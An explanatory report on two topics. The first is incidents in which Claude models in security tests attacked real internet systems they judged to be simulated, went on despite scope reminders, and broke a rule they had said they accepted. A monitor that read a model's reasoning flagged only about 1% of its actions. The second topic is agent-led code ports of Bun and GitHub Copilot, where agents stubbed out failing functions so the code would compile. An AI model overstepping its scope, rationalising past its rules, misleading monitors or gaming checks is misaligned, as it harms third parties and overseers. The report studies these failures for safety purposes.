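Anthropic added stronger signs of the real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The share of reruns in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. This suggests that misreading the evidence was not the only problem. A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

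Reminders of the task's limits also lost their effect quickly. Anthropic inserted a message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The table shows how often Mythos 5 then stopped.

| Model turns since the reminder | Reruns in which it stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the context after three turns, so the model had not lost the information. Anthropic suspects the model's continuing activity gave it a kind of momentum.

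In several of the runs, the model also could not finish the task honestly. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept the command from working. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing its target every time. The option was less effective once the model had built up a case for continuing. From the point where it was considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

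Pressure to finish could cause the biased reading of evidence. During Mythos 5's development, Anthropic had early versions of training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it hit a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

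Trust in the prompt explains the models' initial behavior better than their later behavior. The research model's beliefs clearly affected whether it stopped. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the real company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real. Pressure to finish better explains Mythos 5's behavior, because its actions hardly changed when its stated beliefs did.

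It is less clear whether Mythos 5 ever fully believed what it wrote. After 234 of its actions, the model called the environment simulated in its reasoning. In 44 of these cases, a tool that translates the model's internal activations into text described the environment as real. But the tool's output is sometimes fabricated, and Anthropic treats the result as a weak hint.

### Rules that depend on knowing what is real

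A rule such as "do not touch real systems" protects a real system only if the agent recognises it as real. If an agent recognises a real system with probability r, and holds back with probability c when it does, the rule prevents a fraction r × c of the harmful actions. An agent that always obeys the rule but recognises only 30% of real systems will still attack the other 70%.

The research model apparently accepted the rule. Anthropic asked it 300 times whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, and it answered no 225 times. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

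The same pattern appeared in simulated exercises that Anthropic built afterwards, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 did not state in any of its harmful runs that both the systems and the people were real, so by its own account it never broke the rule. These rates may overstate the risk on real systems, because the models were right that the exercises were simulated.

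An agent's false belief can also spread to its monitor. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it read the model's reasoning and came to believe that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and their results, it flagged about 50%.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends phrasing limits as instructions instead of claims. If somebody misconfigures the network, "You do not have internet access" becomes false, but "You should not access the internet" still applies. Anthropic also wants every prompt to state which targets and actions are in scope, so a model does not have to decide what is real.

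Stating limits more clearly does not guarantee that a model will follow them. Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, along with 16 other pieces of information about the maintainer and the real internet. The model still attacked in 3 of 25 reruns, which a sealed network would have prevented whether the model treated the target as real or simulated.

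### Whether the test setup was to blame

In July, Anthropic mostly blamed the setup. It had told the models that they had no internet access and then connected them to the internet, so it said they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction clarifying that the models had not escaped from their environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* argues that, because one partner built all four tests, the incidents reflect a problem with the supply of evaluations rather than four independent model failures.

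The objection is right about the immediate cause, since a properly sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But in September Anthropic withdrew the interpretation it gave in July. It now says the configuration error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour, that its pre-release testing had missed.

The strongest support for this is that other models behaved differently in the same faulty setup. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns from the point where it committed to publishing its code. Given the same history, Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 held back every time, and Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time. But the newer models were not always better, as Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the research model began attacking its target's neighbours.

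The British incident also counts against blaming the false prompt alone. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation, the model attacked in every rerun, even with 16 pieces of added evidence, although it usually said when asked that the attack would harm a real person. AISI (2026) also accepts responsibility for the test environment, writing that such environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

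AISI's study covers only the British incident. It is independent of Anthropic's study, though the two groups shared their findings as they worked. In September, METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 simulated scenarios, in which later Claude models did much better. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test.

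## Large software rewrites that stayed on course

In May 2026, Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a single program, and the new version passed every test of the original. This is strong evidence that agents need not drift on long tasks, although some Claude models in Anthropic's security tests kept relying on a false premise for hours despite plenty of evidence against it.

Bun, a program that runs software written in JavaScript, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Many of Bun's crashes came from memory-handling mistakes, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

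Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it. Agents did the rewrite between 3 and 14 May under Sumner's supervision, using about $165,000 worth of tokens. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and sells the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

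### Dividing the work

Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table. The agents that translated the code worked from the guide and the table. Sumner tried the procedure on three source files before applying it to all 1,448.

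About 50 automated workflows ran the port. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once, 16 in each of four copies of the code.

The reviewers saw the changes but none of the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This makes it harder for a writer's mistaken belief to spread to its reviewers, as Mythos 5's belief in a simulation spread to the monitor that read its reasoning. In one case, the new code passed a block of memory to another library to release later, but Rust would have released it by then. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the error.

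### From 16,000 errors to none

None of the first draft worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, roughly one for every 33 lines of the original. One mistake can cause several errors, so the agents may have made fewer than 16,000 mistakes, but the port succeeded even though they clearly made many.

The workflow used the compiler's errors as its list of work. For each crate, a package of Rust code, it ran the compiler's checks, saved the errors to a file and assigned agents to fix them. No agent had to remember what remained to be done, because the next check would produce a new list from the code. By contrast, the agents that Min and Chen studied often acted on next steps that had been made up in a summary. To keep the agents from interfering with one another, Sumner did not let them run the compiler between checks, so their list became increasingly out of date until the next check.

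Once the program compiled, similar loops worked through crashes in Bun's commands and then through failing tests, about 100 test files at a time. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the old and new versions could run the same tests. The Linux run had 60,624 tests, which made almost 1.4 million checks.

From 8 May, servers also ran the tests on six platforms, more than 20 times a day on average, though some runs covered only part of the suite. Within two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Three builds before the final one passed on every platform, but others in between failed. New mistakes or unreliable tests may have caused these failures. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an outside reading of the project's history, found a separate series of changes to stabilise unreliable tests.

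Before merging the new version into Bun's main code, Sumner checked that the tests were really running and that the agents had not skipped any.

### What went wrong during the port

About two minutes into the full translation, the agents began interfering with one another. One ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes in the shared folder, another ran the command that restores them, and then one ran a command that discards them. An agent could therefore lose its work because of another agent's command, and would not know until it looked at the files again. Sumner then banned such commands in the workflow.

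Later, Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, and they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. The stand-ins compiled because the compiler checks whether code follows Rust's rules, not whether it does its job. The agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

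Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems like these. When he found one, he changed the instructions that had produced the bad code instead of correcting the code by hand.

### One component at a time at GitHub

GitHub rewrote the harness behind its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that the rewrite produced 800,000 lines of production code. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the port. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that it took about three and a half months and used around $120,000 in tokens and roughly three weeks of Toub's time. Toub estimates that a whole team would previously have needed a year or two.

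GitHub promoted its migration of the Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. But no human read all 800,000 lines.

Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once because an incremental port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub ported its Copilot runtime incrementally despite needing such code. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a port made through 128 pull requests (proposed sets of changes), with automated tests, human review, and an interface that let Rust and TypeScript run together. GitHub published 135 releases during the port, more than one a day, so the early components were in use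 long before the last ones were ready. If a new component caused a problem, the engineers had only a small part of the program to search.

The old program also kept changing during the port because the rest of the team continued to expand it (Toub, quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). An agent that read a component on Monday could therefore be relying on outdated information by Friday unless it read the code again.

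### How checks keep errors from compounding

In both projects, the agents could reread the files to see the true state of the work, compare the new program with the old one, and undo mistakes. Each compiler run or test was an external check, because its result depended on the code and not on what an agent believed about it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability e. After every m steps, a test reveals whether there has been a mistake, and if so the agent discards those m steps and repeats them. A batch succeeds with probability (1 − e)^m, so a task of n steps requires an average of

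n / (1 − e)^m

steps of work. The table shows the result when e is 1%.

| Steps between tests | Work needed, as a multiple of n |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |

The exponent contains the interval between tests, not the task length n, so a task twice as long needs only twice as much work. Compounding errors therefore need not limit a long task, and frequent fixes help here as they do in the Kalman filter. Repairing a mistake, as Bun's agents did, usually takes less work than repeating the whole batch.

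In the model, the test catches every mistake. If it instead misses a share u of them, roughly n × e × u mistakes survive. With 100,000 steps, an error rate of 1% and a test that misses 1% of mistakes, about ten remain. These may affect only a few functions, whereas one misread room swap makes every later arrangement wrong.

### Defects that the tests missed

If checks kept the port accurate, the surviving mistakes should be ones the checks could not detect. By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 regressions (things that worked before the port and then broke), about one for every 28,000 lines of the original. He describes four of these regressions.

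| Cause | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rust removes certain checks from release builds, including any action written inside them | In some React projects, live updating of a page during development broke, but only in release builds |
| The old code ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, while a Rust function treated it as a fatal error | Reading such text crashed the program |
| The port left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048 | Projects with more than 270,272 stored file names crashed |
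| The old code handled colour markers before inserting text, the new code afterwards | The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

The temporary value most resembles state drift. According to a comment in the code, the proper number was supposed to be filled in during a later phase of the port, but it never was. The compiler accepted both 64 and 2,048, so the unfinished work never appeared on the list of errors.

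The lower limit also exposed a mistake that the agents had copied from the old Zig program, which was a reliable guide to how the new program should behave only where the old code was correct.

The count of 19 is probably too low, because Sumner published it before the first stable release. By then, an automated system had run Bun's parsers on unusual inputs 100 billion times. This led to about 15 more proposed fixes, though some of the bugs they address may be older than the port.

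Engineer's Codex argues that agents miss the hidden behaviour of old systems. Bun's developers later took more precautions against this when they ported a tool that checks TypeScript code for errors. Sumner (2026) reports in *Bun v1.4.3* that the new tool passed all 51,210 of TypeScript's conformance tests, but that these were not enough. So the developers deliberately misconfigured 72 well-known projects, ran the old and new tools on them, and compared the file, position and code of every error. This comparison can reveal differences that nobody thought to test for.

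### Fourteen weeks from merge to release

The 11 days cover only the work up to passing the tests. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable version in Rust on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists a series of announced release dates that passed without a release, starting on 7 July.

Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that open pull requests from Bun's automated account rose from 1,277 to 2,475 between 9 and 27 July. Several Anthropic employees were also working on the code by then. Lockwood suggests that the true cost was approaching $800,000, but this figure depends on a guess that spending continued at $10,000 a day.

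The delay does not show how much of the port needed repair, because the release also added many new features and fixed over 2,900 issues. The Rust version was good enough for Anthropic to use in its own coding agent, Claude Code, from 17 June. The blogger Simon Willison found independent evidence of this in his copy of Claude Code, which contained 563 Rust file names. By the end of October, Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, was offering Bun 1.4.4 to its customers (Allam, 2026, *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier*).

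Some users did have to change their code. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) records four things that broke when its author upgraded. Bun's release notes list deliberate changes in behaviour, so the breakages may not have been porting errors.

### Work without a program to copy

Engineer's Codex argues that building something new is harder for agents than porting, because it is often unclear what the finished program should do. In March 2026, Microsoft reported on an AI coding agent that made ordinary changes to dotnet/runtime, millions of lines of code at the core of its .NET software. About 68% of the agent's pull requests succeeded, compared with 87% of those from Microsoft staff.

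This is only weak evidence for the explanation, though it fits. The experiment began in May 2025 and used much weaker models than those of late 2026, and a typical change would have been far smaller than a port. The staff also had no old program to copy, so their higher success rate must have had another cause. METR's finding that newer models do less well on open-ended work is more relevant, but such work can be harder for reasons other than a lack of checks.

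The ports had other advantages, including an expert supervisor and a large budget. Neither Sumner nor Toub repeated the work without tests for comparison. The closest controlled evidence comes from smaller tasks. A checker helped agents on LOCA-Bench, and access to the current files helped them in CompAct-Bench.

In another rebuild, one engineer reproduced 94% of the programming interface of Next.js, a popular web framework, in a week for about $1,100 in tokens, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*. According to the project's announcement, the approach had four preconditions, including a well-specified interface to copy, and would work much less well if any one were missing.

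### A selected sample

The published cases cannot show how often such projects succeed. Engineer's Codex also lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, all finished or under way. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) adds one at Microsoft, which moved another agent's runtime from Python to Rust while people were using it. Companies have little reason to announce a port they abandon, so the list could look much the same even if most attempts had been abandoned. Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft also benefit from publishing their successes, which advertise the kind of tool they sell.

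Two successes show that long tasks don't have to drift, but estimating the success rate would require a list of projects chosen before anyone knew their outcomes. Lockwood notes that two other well-publicised projects, Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's FastRender web browser, had gone months without changes by late July. They may have failed, or they may have been demonstrations that nobody intended to maintain.
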